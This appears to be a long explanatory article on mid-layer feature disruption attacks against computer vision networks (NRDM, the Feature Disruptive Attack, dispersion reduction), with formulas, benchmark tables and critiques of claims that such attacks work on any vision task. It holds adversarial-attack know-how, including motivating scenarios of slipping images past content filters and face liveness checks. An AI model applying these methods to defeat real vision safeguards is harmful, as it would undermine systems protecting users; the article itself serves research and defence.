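# Mid-layer feature disruption attacks and the claim that they work on any vision task

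## What feature disruption attacks are and what task-agnostic can mean

A feature disruption attack changes each pixel of an image by an amount that people hardly notice, choosing the changes that most distort a neural network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Most other attacks on vision systems target the output, for instance by making a classifier give any answer except "dog" for a picture of a dog. The name comes from *FDA* (2019), short for Feature Disruptive Attack. The best-known example is dispersion reduction, which *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2019) proposed as an attack on many vision tasks at once.

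Proponents of these attacks argue that because different networks compute similar low-level features, a perturbation that ruins those features should harm any vision task. Papers often call such attacks "task-agnostic", a term that covers at least three different claims. Telling these claims apart requires some knowledge of how vision networks are built.

### Layers, feature maps, backbones and heads

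A vision network is a stack of layers. The first layer takes the pixels as input, each later layer takes the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces the answer. The feature map of layer k for an image x, written Fₖ(x), is the array of activations that the layer produces for that image.

Most networks divide into a backbone, which extracts features, and a head, which turns them into labels, boxes, masks or text. Engineers commonly train a backbone on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then reuse it with a new head. One head might draw boxes around cars, and another might label every pixel as road, sky or pavement. *FDA* points out that captioning, image retrieval and style transfer also rely on features from such networks.

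One of the two main designs for vision models is the convolutional network, in which layers slide small learned filters across their input. Each filter produces one channel, a grid showing how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. Early layers have large grids and respond to edges and colours, while later layers have smaller grids and more channels, and respond to textures, parts and whole objects. In VGG-16, an older convolutional network that attackers often use, the third block of layers outputs 256 channels of 56 by 56 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

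A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a patch token. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the same image gives 196 tokens. Many of these networks add a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and collects information from the other tokens for the classification head. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets tokens exchange information, even between opposite corners of the image, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. The feature map is a table with one row per token. A classification head may use only the class token while a segmentation head uses the patch tokens, so damage to one set of rows does not necessarily affect every head.

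### Attacks that use the label

An ordinary attack on a classifier starts from a loss J(x, y), a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label y. In training, the network's weights change so as to lower the loss. The attacker instead holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to raise the loss. The simplest such attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step:

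x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The perturbation budget ε (epsilon) is the largest change allowed to any pixel, usually 8 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Iterative versions take several smaller steps of size α, recompute the gradient each time, and keep the total change within the budget.

Computing a gradient requires a network's weights, and an attacker often does not have the target's weights. The attacker therefore computes the perturbation on another network, called the surrogate, and tests the image on the target. Success on the target is called transfer. More steps can make transfer worse because the perturbation can overfit to the surrogate. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) used the convolutional network Inception-v3 as the surrogate, with a budget of 16. Ten small steps fooled the surrogate on every image but fooled a related network, Inception-v4,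 on only 22.8%. A single FGSM step fooled Inception-v4 on 28.2%.

Four label-based attacks serve as the usual baselines, and the last three are remedies for this overfitting:

- PGD (projected gradient descent), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard strong attack, takes repeated gradient steps from a random starting point near the image and projects each result back into the budget.
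- MI-FGSM, the method of Dong and colleagues, accumulates the gradients of earlier steps and follows the sign of the running total, which raised the figure for Inception-v4 to 48.8%.
- DIM, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, randomly resizes and pads the image, with a set probability, before computing each gradient.
- TI-DIM, from Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, adds a smoothing of the gradient that approximates an average over many slightly shifted copies of the image.

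All four need a label and a classification loss, so they are awkward to use when the attacker does not know whether the target classifies images, finds objects or reads text.

### Moving the loss inside the network

A feature disruption attack keeps the gradient steps and the budget but replaces the loss. The attacker chooses a layer k of the surrogate and a function g that scores its feature map. Each step runs the image forward as far as layer k, computes g, works out how g depends on the pixels, moves the pixels accordingly and clips the result. If the aim is to make g small, one step is:

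x′ ← clip(x′ − α · ∇ₓg(Fₖ(x′)), x − ε, x + ε)

Clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. If g depends only on the feature map, the later layers and the head do not affect it.

The function g can take many forms. It can measure the distance between the feature map and that of the clean image, which the attacker maximises. (If g is a squared distance, both g and its gradient are zero at the clean image, so the attack has to start from a slightly randomised copy.) It can also measure a property of the feature map alone. For example, Lu and colleagues minimise the standard deviation of the activations. Some attacks weight the activations by their importance for the correct class, and computing these weights requires the label and the head even though the loss is on internal features.

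Lu and colleagues give a reason why the attack should also harm networks that perform other tasks. They observe that lower layers detect simple features, and hypothesise that these early features "share many similarities across CV [computer vision] models". If the attack leaves the features uninformative, the following layers have nothing useful to work with, whatever the task. Lu and colleagues conclude that such distortions are "ideally suited to fool any CV model".

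The experiments measure how far other networks' scores fall, which tests a consequence of the hypothesis but does not compare the features themselves. The argument also leaves out a step, because two networks might compute similar features for ordinary photographs and still respond differently to a perturbation optimised against only one of them.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found that attacks transferred between pairs of models 98% of the time when the models arranged their features in nearly the same geometry, 33% when the match was looser, and 5% when the models' training data gave them no common structure. These were label-directed attacks, but the results suggest that models can share features to varying degrees.

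Researchers also disagree about which features networks share. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) compared attacks on image classifiers and concluded that perturbations of the output layer's features are too specific to one model, while those of a well-chosen intermediate layer are more specific to the data or task. This is a good reason to attack the middle of a network, but not to expect damage on every task. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) restates the original hypothesis more narrowly, saying that different architectures often extract similar high-level features "when processing the same visual task". This version concerns deep features, whereas Lu and colleagues wrote about early ones, and it does not extend to other tasks.

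Training can separate two networks even when their architecture is the same. The main example is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues formulate as a contest between two optimisations:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights θ to reduce that loss. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of images and then updates the network on the attacked versions. This produces an adversarially trained model, whose output changes less under small perturbations.

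Defended networks seem to use images differently from normally trained ones. Dong and colleagues, in the TI-DIM paper, mapped the image regions behind each prediction and found similar maps among normally trained networks but different maps in defended networks, including an adversarially trained one. In the momentum paper, MI-FGSM perturbations from Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 on 48.8% of images but an adversarially trained Inception-v3 on only 15.1%. Changing the training protected the target more than changing the architecture did. MI-FGSM attacks the output, so these results don't show whether a feature loss would do better.

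### Three meanings of task-agnostic

The weakest meaning of "task-agnostic" is that the loss needs no label or head, which readers can check in the definition of g. Dispersion reduction meets this standard, but an attack that weights activations by their importance for the correct class does not. A label-free loss lets the attacker use unlabelled images, but that doesn't show how much damage the attack does or to what.

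A stronger meaning is that one perturbed image harms several tasks on the same backbone. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) studies a version of this problem in which the attacker has no access to the task under attack. Attacking a visible task through its label can also harm the hidden task, but mostly when the two behave alike. A test of this meaning needs a single perturbed image, several heads on one backbone, and a score for each head before and after the attack. The heads should do different kinds of work, because ten classifiers with different label sets would show little. Random noise of the same size is a useful control. Success would not be very surprising, because every head depends on the features the attack damages directly.

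In the strongest sense, "task-agnostic" means that one image disrupts models across tasks, even when the attacker never had their backbones. This is the claim in "any CV model", and it needs the most evidence. To test it, the targets have to differ from the surrogate in architecture and training as well as in task. This is easy to get wrong because a model for a new task may have a backbone similar to the surrogate's. For example, Lu and colleagues used ResNet-152 as one of their surrogates, and several of their target detectors had a ResNet-50 backbone, a smaller member of the same family. Their other surrogates, VGG-16 and Inception-v3, give a stricter test against those detectors.

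The comparison also needs label-based baselines with the same budget and a similar number of steps. Perturbations aimed at a label can also harm performance on other tasks, so only the difference between the two attacks is evidence that targeting features helps. Lu and colleagues ran their baselines both at the usual settings and with the larger steps and longer runs of their own attack. The longer runs made the baselines considerably stronger.

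### Measuring the damage

For classifiers, the standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked images that the target misclassifies. A higher rate means a more effective attack. The common measures for other tasks track the target's performance, so an effective attack lowers them.

Object detection uses mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a true box enough. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Average precision summarises the trade-off between precision and recall for one class, and mAP is the mean over classes. Segmentation uses mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region is divided by the number in either, and the results are averaged over classes.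 Both measures are usually given on a scale from 0 to 100.

Interpreting any of these numbers requires the target's score on clean images. A detector at 20 mAP under attack may have started at 60 or at 25. For some tests, Lu and colleagues treat the target's own output on the clean image as the correct answer, which sets the starting score to 100. This measures how much the attack changed the output, including output that was already wrong.

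When testing attacks on classifiers, researchers usually discard images that the network already gets wrong, because otherwise its ordinary mistakes would count as successes for the attack. In the momentum paper, Dong and colleagues kept 1,000 images that all seven of their networks classified correctly, and Xie and colleagues chose 5,000 by the same rule.

This can be very misleading for adversarially trained models, because they tend to be less accurate on clean images. In the survey and benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), perturbations computed on ResNet-50 with the plain iterative version of FGSM had a success rate of 7.5% against an ordinary vision transformer and 39.7% against an adversarially trained model. Taken at face value, these rates would mean that the adversarially trained model was about five times easier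 to fool, even though it was trained to resist attacks.

The more likely explanation is clean error, which the benchmark does not list. Its adversarially trained model comes from *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which introduced a form of adversarial training that takes less compute. That paper's ImageNet models, also ResNet-50s, misclassified 39.1% of clean images when trained with a budget of 2 and 44.6% with a budget of 4. Wang and colleagues do not specify which version they used, and they tested on a separate set of 1,000 images, so these rates cannot safely be subtracted from the benchmark's figure. But if the model misclassifies a similar share of those images without the attack, the attack hardly affected it.

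## The first label-free feature attacks, 2018 and 2019

The first tests of attacks across vision tasks used label-based losses. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017), perturbations from a segmentation network lowered the mAP of a detector with the same VGG-16 backbone from 68.9 to 56.3. Perturbations from that detector lowered the mAP of a second detector, which had a different backbone, only from 56.8 to 55.0. In these tests, transfer depended more on a shared architecture than on a shared task. However, the perturbations were typically smaller than one unit on the scale of 0 to 255, and larger ones might have transferred better.

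### Neural representation distortion

In *Distorting Neural Representations to Generate Highly Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2018), Naseer, Khan and colleagues described an attack that doesn't use labels. They reasoned that if ImageNet features are general enough to serve many tasks, a perturbation that distorts those features should be general too.

They also found that when they ran the iterative version of FGSM on Inception-v3 for more steps, from 2 up to 10, it distorted the network's internal features less and transferred less well to Inception-v4. With MI-FGSM, neither distortion nor transfer declined. This is thin evidence that distortion causes transfer, since it covers only two attacks on one pair of networks, but it gave them a reason to try maximising distortion directly.

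The resulting attack, the neural representation distortion method (NRDM), maximises the squared difference between the attacked and the clean features:

L(x′) = ‖Fₖ(x′) − Fₖ(x)‖², with every pixel of x′ within ε of its value in x

Layer k is conv3.3, the last convolution in the third block of VGG-16. Adding more layers to the loss increased computation and hardly helped.

The gradient of L is 2Jᵀ(Fₖ(x′) − Fₖ(x)), where J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. This is zero at the clean image, so NRDM adds random noise to the image before the first step. Naseer and colleagues chose noise over a more elaborate transformation, which they thought might bias the result.

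The noise shifts the features slightly, and each later step enlarges the shift. Near the clean image, features change roughly in proportion to the perturbation δ, so the gradient is about 2JᵀJδ. Multiplying by JᵀJ strengthens the parts of the noise to which layer k is most sensitive, so random noise can become an effective perturbation.

### NRDM on other networks and other tasks

In their main transfer test, Naseer and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style images, using VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. The table gives the share of images each target still classified correctly, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The last two targets had ensemble adversarial training, which uses training images with perturbations computed on several other networks.

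| Target | Clean | MI-FGSM | DIM | NRDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 95.3 | 16.9 | 12.9 | 5.1 |
| Inception-v4 | 97.7 | 18.7 | 15.2 | 6.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 96.1 | 24.9 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 100.0 | 26.1 | 19.7 | 13.6 |
| VGG-19 | 85.5 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 94.3 | 38.8 | 31.6 | 27.7 |
| Inception-v3, ensemble training | 90.2 | 42.5 | 32.1 | 54.2 |
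| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble training | 96.9 | 64.2 | 56.3 | 75.3 |

NRDM did the most damage to four of the five normally trained targets. None of the four is a VGG network, so these results show real transfer. However, the comparison was uneven. NRDM ran for up to 100 steps, each as large as the whole budget according to the published algorithm, while MI-FGSM and DIM took 10 steps of 1.6. Naseer and colleagues justify the difference with a plot, covering only one surrogate and one target, in which the two label-based attacks reach full strength within ten steps and NRDM keeps improving.

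NRDM was clearly the weakest of the three attacks against ensemble training. Naseer and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the label-based attacks benefit from information about the classifier's decisions, which NRDM ignores.

Models trained with Mądry and colleagues' stronger form of adversarial training were even harder to attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, NRDM with a budget of 8 lowered a normally trained network's accuracy from 80.6% to 24.0%, but lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 87.6% to 87.0%. The label-based attacks also failed against the adversarially trained network.

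Defenders can also use a loss that needs no labels. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses feature distortion to make attacked images and trains a purifier on them. The purifier is a network that tries to remove the perturbation before another network processes the image.

The cross-task tests also used VGG-16 as the surrogate. On 233 driving scenes, the segmentation network SegNet-Basic labelled 79.7% of pixels correctly without an attack, 52.5% with a budget of 8 and 32.6% with a budget of 16. On about 40,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, the detector RetinaNet scored 53.8 mAP without an attack, and 22.8 and 5.2 at the same two budgets. Filtering the attacked images first gave little protection. The best filter raised RetinaNet's score under the stronger attack from 5.2 to 9.6, but lowered its score on clean images by 11 points.

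In both results, the attack seems to have transferred to another backbone as well as another task. SegNet-Basic is a small network with its own encoder, and RetinaNet usually has a ResNet backbone, although Naseer and colleagues do not specify theirs. They did not test a label-based attack or random noise on either target, so the results do not show how much of the damage came from attacking features.

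Naseer and colleagues hypothesised that such perturbations are "ideally suited to fool any deep network", whatever its vision task. A year later, in November 2019, Lu and colleagues used almost the same words in a paper they described as the first to study cross-task attacks.

### The Feature Disruptive Attack

A squared distance measures only the size of the changes in a feature map. Suppose a channel that responds to fur has an activation of 6 for a picture of a dog. Raising the activation to 12 adds as much to the distance as lowering it to 0, even though the higher value might make the dog easier to recognise.

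The Feature Disruptive Attack, which *FDA* introduced in 2019, gives each activation a direction. At every position in the clean feature map of layer i, it takes the mean across channels. Activations above that mean form the set Hᵢ and those below it form the set Lᵢ. The attack then maximises

Σᵢ [ log ‖Fᵢ(x′) on Lᵢ‖ − log ‖Fᵢ(x′) on Hᵢ‖ ]

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares, and the sum runs over every layer that applies a nonlinear function. If four channels have activations of 6, 1, 1 and 0 at some position, the mean is 2, so the attack tries to lower the 6 and raise the other three. The two sets stay fixed while the image changes.

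The logarithms make each layer's score depend on the ratio between the two norms, so layers with large activations don't dominate the sum. The gradient also isn't generally zero at the clean image, so this attack can start there without added noise.

The loss uses no label. Instead, it uses high activations as a proxy for those that support the network's prediction, which *FDA* acknowledges is only an approximation. In *Supplementary for FDA*, Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) attacked the large convolutional network PNASNet using its own weights. The attack fooled the network on 99% of images with the mean across channels, but on only 73% with a median over the whole feature map. A mean over the whole map also reached 99%, so the average did not need to be local.

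### How much of the clean image survives a label-based attack

Label-based attacks can change a network's answer while leaving much of the image's information in its features, and this finding motivated the Feature Disruptive Attack. *FDA* supports the finding partly with feature inversion, which searches for an image whose features match a given feature map. Inverting the features of a PGD-attacked image gave a picture very similar to the one from the clean image. After the Feature Disruptive Attack, the original content was no longer recognisable in pictures inverted from the later layers. However, these are selected examples, and the pictures also depend on the constraints that make the search produce natural-looking images.

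The Feature Disruptive Attack's advantage over PGD depends on the architecture. One comparison measured the cosine distance between clean and attacked features at the input to the classification layer, with a budget of 8 and ten steps for each attack. Cosine distance is 0 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. On ResNet-152, the distance was 0.81 for the Feature Disruptive Attack and at most 0.60 for three versions of PGD. On Inception-v3, it was 0.55 against 0.51. With a budget of 16 and 20 steps, Ganeshan and colleagues found that one version of PGD moved the features slightly further than their own attack on two of five networks.

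*FDA* also argues that the attack success rate hides this difference, and proposes two metrics to add to it. Both start by ranking all the classes by the network's confidence, with rank 1 for its answer:

- Old Label's New Rank (OLNR) is the rank, after the attack, of the class that the network predicted before it.
- New Label's Old Rank (NLOR) is the rank, before the attack, of the class that the network predicts after it.

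If an attack changes the top prediction from "tabby cat" to "tiger cat", previously the runner-up, and "tabby cat" drops to second place, both metrics are 2. The attack counts as a full success even though the network still extracts almost all the information it needs from the picture. Higher values mean more damage, and the reported figure is the mean over misclassified images.

The next table gives results for attacks on Inception-v3 that use its own weights, a budget of 4 and five steps. One version of PGD moves the image away from the predicted class, and the other moves it towards the class with the lowest predicted probability.

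| Attack | Images fooled | NLOR | OLNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, away from the predicted class | 99.2% | 62 | 525 |
| PGD, towards the least likely class | 89.1% | 599 | 92 |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | 99.8% | 550 | 669 |

Each version of PGD scores high on one metric and low on the other, while the Feature Disruptive Attack scores high on both. ImageNet classifiers choose among 1,000 classes, so a class picked at random would rank about 500th on average. An NLOR of 550 means that the new label has little to do with the classes the network originally ranked highly. These scores measure damage to the surrogate itself, not transfer to other networks.

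### Captioning and style transfer

If label-based attacks leave useful information in the features, other heads should still be able to use it. *FDA* tests this on Show-and-Tell, a captioning system that uses features from Inception-v3. Show-and-Tell's developers started from the ImageNet version of Inception-v3 and trained it for two million more steps on captioning. The attacker had only the ImageNet version.

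The main score, CIDEr, measures how closely a caption matches human-written captions. Clean images scored 103.2. With a budget of 8 and ten steps, two versions of PGD and MI-FGSM lowered the score to between 47 and 49, and the Feature Disruptive Attack lowered it to 4.9. Pure noise in place of a photograph scored 2.8, so captions under the Feature Disruptive Attack had lost nearly all connection with the image. The advantage was already large at a budget of 4, where the best label-based attack lowered the score to 63.2 and the Feature Disruptive Attack lowered it to 16.3.

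This is good evidence that attacking features can help across several tasks on one backbone, because every attack had the same surrogate, budget and number of steps. But the surrogate and the target shared an architecture and most of their training history, so the result does not test whether such attacks work on backbones that the attacker never had.

The evidence on style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture, is a set of example images with no score. One method adjusts an image until its deep features match the photograph's content and the other picture's style. Photographs attacked with PGD could still be used as the content, but those attacked with the Feature Disruptive Attack produced badly damaged results.

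A faster method uses one network to produce the repainted image directly. The attacker had that network's weights, so the attack did not involve transfer between networks. *FDA* claims that attacks like PGD are infeasible here because the network has no final classification layer to supply a gradient. The missing layer does rule out a classification loss, but an attacker could still use PGD to maximise the change in the output image.

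### Transfer to other backbones

The only results for the Feature Disruptive Attack on unrelated networks are in the supplement, and all of them are on classification. Ganeshan and colleagues used a budget of 16 and ten steps. The attack had reduced captions almost to noise on a related backbone, but on unrelated networks it did no better overall than MI-FGSM, an ordinary label-based attack. When crafted on VGG-16, it fooled Inception-v3 on 90.9% of images and PNASNet on 85.3%, against 90% and 88% for MI-FGSM. When crafted on ResNet-152, the figures were 56.6% and 44.1%, against 61% and 52%.

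*Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compared both feature attacks with the baselines under the same settings, giving every attack ten steps and a budget of 16. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 on 80.3% of images, the Feature Disruptive Attack on 76.1% and NRDM on 73.6%. MI-FGSM also beat both feature attacks on the other five targets. This reverses the order Naseer and colleagues reported, at least for NRDM.

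NRDM's advantage over MI-FGSM depended heavily on the surrogate. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NRDM beat MI-FGSM on five of six targets. Its lead was 19 points on Inception-v4, a close relative, but only 2 points on ResNet-152 and almost nothing on the VGG networks. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, by contrast, NRDM led on every target except ResNet-50, the surrogate's relative.

These conditions suited neither attack. Naseer and colleagues had designed NRDM for many more than ten steps, and the comparison applied the Feature Disruptive Attack to a single layer, although the original covers the whole network. The advantage of these two attacks over label-based ones seems to depend on the settings and the surrogate.

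The results vary even more against adversarially trained targets. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (2022), Zhang, Wu and colleagues made perturbations on Inception-v3 and tested them on a version of the same network with ensemble adversarial training. MI-FGSM fooled it on 16.0% of images, NRDM on 9.8% and the Feature Disruptive Attack on 8.9%. The order reversed when the perturbations came from a ResNet and the target was an Inception-v3 with simpler adversarial training, with MI-FGSM at 26.4%, NRDM at 39.5% and the Feature Disruptive Attack at 51.2%.

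The Feature Disruptive Attack could fail even when it did not have to transfer to another model. Ganeshan and colleagues used it on a CIFAR-10 model trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, with that model's own weights and a budget of 8. It fooled the model on 7% of images, compared with 29% for the strongest version of PGD.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the limited transfer of both attacks to how they weigh activations. Some activations in a middle layer support the correct class and others count against it, so an attacker should weaken the first group and strengthen the second. NRDM disturbs both groups without distinguishing them. The Feature Disruptive Attack tries to separate them, but only by whether each activation is above or below the average, and it gives no extra weight to the activations that matter most to the prediction.

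## Dispersion reduction, 2020

Dispersion reduction pushes all the activations in one layer toward the same value, whatever they were before the attack. NRDM and the Feature Disruptive Attack instead use the clean image's features as a reference.

Jia, Lu and colleagues introduced the method in May 2019 in *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, with a test on commercial vision services. Six months later, Lu and colleagues expanded that paper into the version that appeared at the CVPR conference in 2020, adding tests on public detection and segmentation networks and an argument for why the attack should work on any task.

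### Contrast in a feature map

Lu and colleagues considered an attacker who has to get past several vision systems at once. For example, a website that blocks pornographic advertisements might run one model that recognises explicit images and another that reads any web address printed in an advertisement. A face login might combine face recognition with a check that the face belongs to a live person. The attacker doesn't know how these models work and can't submit trial images to them, so a single perturbation computed on a public classifier has to work against all of them.

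The idea for the attack came from image contrast. Lowering a photograph's contrast turns its light and dark areas into similar greys, which makes objects hard to see. Lu and colleagues presumed that lowering the "contrast" of a feature map would have a similar effect on a network. A strong activation marks a place where the image matches a filter's pattern, so if every activation has the same value, the feature map no longer carries information about which patterns are in the image or where they are.

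They measure this contrast by the standard deviation. For a feature map with activations a₁ to aₙ and mean ā, the loss is

g = Std(a) = √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² / (n − 1) ]

The sum runs over all channels and positions together. Lu and colleagues chose the standard deviation because it is simple, but other measures of spread, such as the Gini coefficient, could replace it.

The attack starts from the clean image. As in other feature disruption attacks, each step computes the loss at layer k, moves the pixels against its gradient to lower the standard deviation, and clips the result to the budget.

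Unlike NRDM, this attack does not need random noise to start, because the gradient of the standard deviation with respect to the activations is zero only when the activations are already equal. The loss also does not constrain the mean, so the activations can converge on any common value, including zero.

The main experiments used a budget of 16, a step size of 4 and 100 steps. The surrogates were the ImageNet classifiers VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152. Lu and colleagues attacked a middle layer of each, including conv3.3 in VGG-16, which NRDM also uses. They chose middle layers after trying the layers of VGG-16 against some of the targets used in the main results, which may have given their attack a slight advantage.

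The published algorithm subtracts the gradient with no step size, although the experiments list one, so it is unclear how far each step moves a pixel. If each step moves every pixel by 4, as in the label-based attacks, a pixel can reach the limit of the budget in four steps, and the remaining steps can only rearrange the perturbation within that limit. Jia and colleagues instead used Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel.

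### Why a smaller spread should lower the correct score

Lu and colleagues support the attack with a simplified model in which everything after layer k is a single linear operation. Each class i has a list of weights wᵢ, one for each activation. The logit of the class, which is the raw score that a classifier converts into a probability, is

yᵢ = wᵢ · a

The next step is to find how the logit of the correct class c changes when the attack reduces the spread. The derivative of Σ(aᵢ − ā)² with respect to aᵢ is 2(aᵢ − ā). Applying the chain rule to the square root gives

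∂Std/∂aᵢ = (aᵢ − ā) / [(n − 1) · Std(a)]

A step of size α against this derivative moves each activation towards the mean, in proportion to its distance from the mean. Multiplying the changes by the weights of the correct class and adding them up gives the change in its logit:

Δy_c = −α · Cov(w_c, a) / Std(a)

Cov(w_c, a) is the covariance between the class's weights and the activations. When it is positive, the class tends to have larger weights where the activations are larger, and the logit falls.

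In the 2020 paper, Lu and colleagues write the derivative with a factor of 2/√(n − 1) where it should be 1/(n − 1), which makes Δy_c too large by a factor of 2√(n − 1). The attacked layer of VGG-16 has 802,816 activations, so the predicted fall is about 1,800 times too large. The mistake doesn't affect the sign, which is what the argument depends on. Jia and colleagues had the derivative right in the first version.

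The assumption that the covariance is positive is a more serious weakness. Lu and colleagues infer it from the fact that the correct class has a much larger logit than the others, which they take to mean that w_c and a are "highly aligned". But a logit has two parts:

w_c · a = n · w̄_c · ā + (n − 1) · Cov(w_c, a)

Here w̄_c is the mean of the weights. The first part can make the logit large even when the covariance is zero or negative. For example, activations (4, 2, 0) and weights (2, 2, 3) give a logit of 12 and a covariance of −1. Halving the spread changes the activations to (3, 2, 1) and raises the logit to 13. A positive covariance is plausible, because a trained network probably gives a class large weights on the patterns typical of it, but a high logit does not guarantee a positive covariance.

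Lu and colleagues extend the argument beyond classification. They let y_c stand for any activation that is useful for a task and large on natural images, and conclude that the attack always reduces it, whatever the task. This conclusion requires the same covariance assumption to hold for every such activation. It also implies that increasing the spread should raise the useful activations, yet a 2021 attack does damage by increasing the spread.

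### When a lower score changes the answer

The linear argument covers one logit at a time, but a classifier's prediction depends on which logit is largest. The following example, which is not in Lu and colleagues' paper, adds a competing class to the same linear model.

Suppose the activations are again (4, 2, 0), the correct class has weights (1, 0, −1), and a rival class has weights (0.5, 0, −0.5). Many networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each logit. Lu and colleagues leave it out for simplicity, but in the last row of the table, the rival has a bias of 1.5.

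| | Before the attack | Spread halved |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (4, 2, 0) | (3, 2, 1) |
| Logit of the correct class | 4 | 2 |
| Logit of the rival | 2 | 1 |
| Logit of the rival with a bias of 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Without the bias, both logits halve and the correct class still has the higher one, as it would until the activations were exactly equal. With the bias, the attack lowers the correct class's logit from 4 to 2 and the other class's from 3.5 to 2.5, so the prediction changes.

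The general rule is simple. If the attack shrinks every deviation from the mean to a fraction t of its original size, the logit of class i becomes

yᵢ(t) = bᵢ + n · w̄ᵢ · ā + t · (n − 1) · Cov(wᵢ, a)

where bᵢ is the bias. The first two terms do not depend on t. Uniform shrinking can therefore overturn the answer only if some rival has a larger fixed part than the correct class. In the example with the bias, the two classes tie at t = 0.75, so the attack has to remove more than a quarter of the spread before the answer changes.

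Object detectors are more exposed to this kind of attack because they usually discard any box whose score is below a threshold. Suppose a detector reports an object only if its score is above 3. If the attack lowers the correct class's score from 4 to 2, the detector misses the object whether or not the rival class has a bias. In segmentation, "background" is usually one of the classes. If the fixed part of its logit is high, the model will label object pixels as background as the spread shrinks.

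In sample pictures from the supplement, objects and segmented regions vanish, and Lu and colleagues report that their attack is more effective than the baselines against smaller objects. These are selected examples, but they fit the threshold explanation. The effect on mAP is less direct, because mAP depends on how a detector ranks its boxes. If all box scores fell together but stayed above the threshold, the ranking and mAP would not change. mAP drops when correct boxes fall below the threshold or when false boxes outrank them.

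Real attacks don't shrink a feature map uniformly, because the attacker controls pixels and not activations. With J as the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, a small gradient step changes the features by approximately

Δa ≈ −α · J Jᵀ(a − ā) / [(n − 1) · Std(a)]

The extra factor JJᵀ makes some activations move much further than others. A small enough step still lowers the standard deviation, but it can also raise the logit of the correct class, even when the covariance is positive. The linear argument therefore gives a reason to try the attack but doesn't prove that it works.

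### Results on detectors and segmentation networks

Lu and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from COCO and 1,000 from PASCAL VOC, another standard collection of labelled photographs. The targets were five detectors and two segmentation networks, DeepLabv3 and FCN, both with a ResNet-101 backbone. Three surrogates and two datasets made 30 detection cases and 12 segmentation cases. They compared dispersion reduction with PGD, MI-FGSM, DIM and TI-DIM, running each baseline once at its usual settings of 20 small steps and once with the 100 larger steps used for dispersion reduction.

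By their count, dispersion reduction did the most damage in 25 of the 30 detection cases and 11 of the 12 segmentation cases. The segmentation figure should be 10, because their table shows another attack doing slightly more damage in two cases, both against DeepLabv3 on VOC. Dispersion reduction lowered mIoU to 21.8 in one case and 27.0 in the other, compared with 21.6 and 26.6 for the best attack in each.

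The next table gives the COCO detection results. In each cell, the first number is the detector's mAP under dispersion reduction and the second is its mAP under the most damaging label-based attack. Lower numbers mean more damage.

| Target and backbone | From VGG-16 | From Inception-v3 | From ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, DarkNet-53 | 19.8 / 19.0 | 24.2 / 27.1 | 22.7 / 22.3 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 5.3 / 5.8 | 8.5 / 10.4 | 6.8 / 8.8 |
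| SSD, MobileNet | 3.9 / 6.5 | 9.0 / 10.4 | 4.7 / 7.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 2.5 / 4.0 | 8.3 / 9.9 | 2.3 / 5.0 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 3.2 / 4.6 | 9.8 / 11.1 | 3.0 / 5.7 |

The five detection comparisons that dispersion reduction lost were all on YOLOv3, two on COCO and three on VOC. The losses on COCO were small, but on VOC TI-DIM won by 3 to 7 points. Across all six YOLOv3 cases, the detector averaged 32.3 mAP under dispersion reduction and 30.2 under TI-DIM with the same number of steps. The other four detectors averaged 7.9 under dispersion reduction and 10.8 under TI-DIM.

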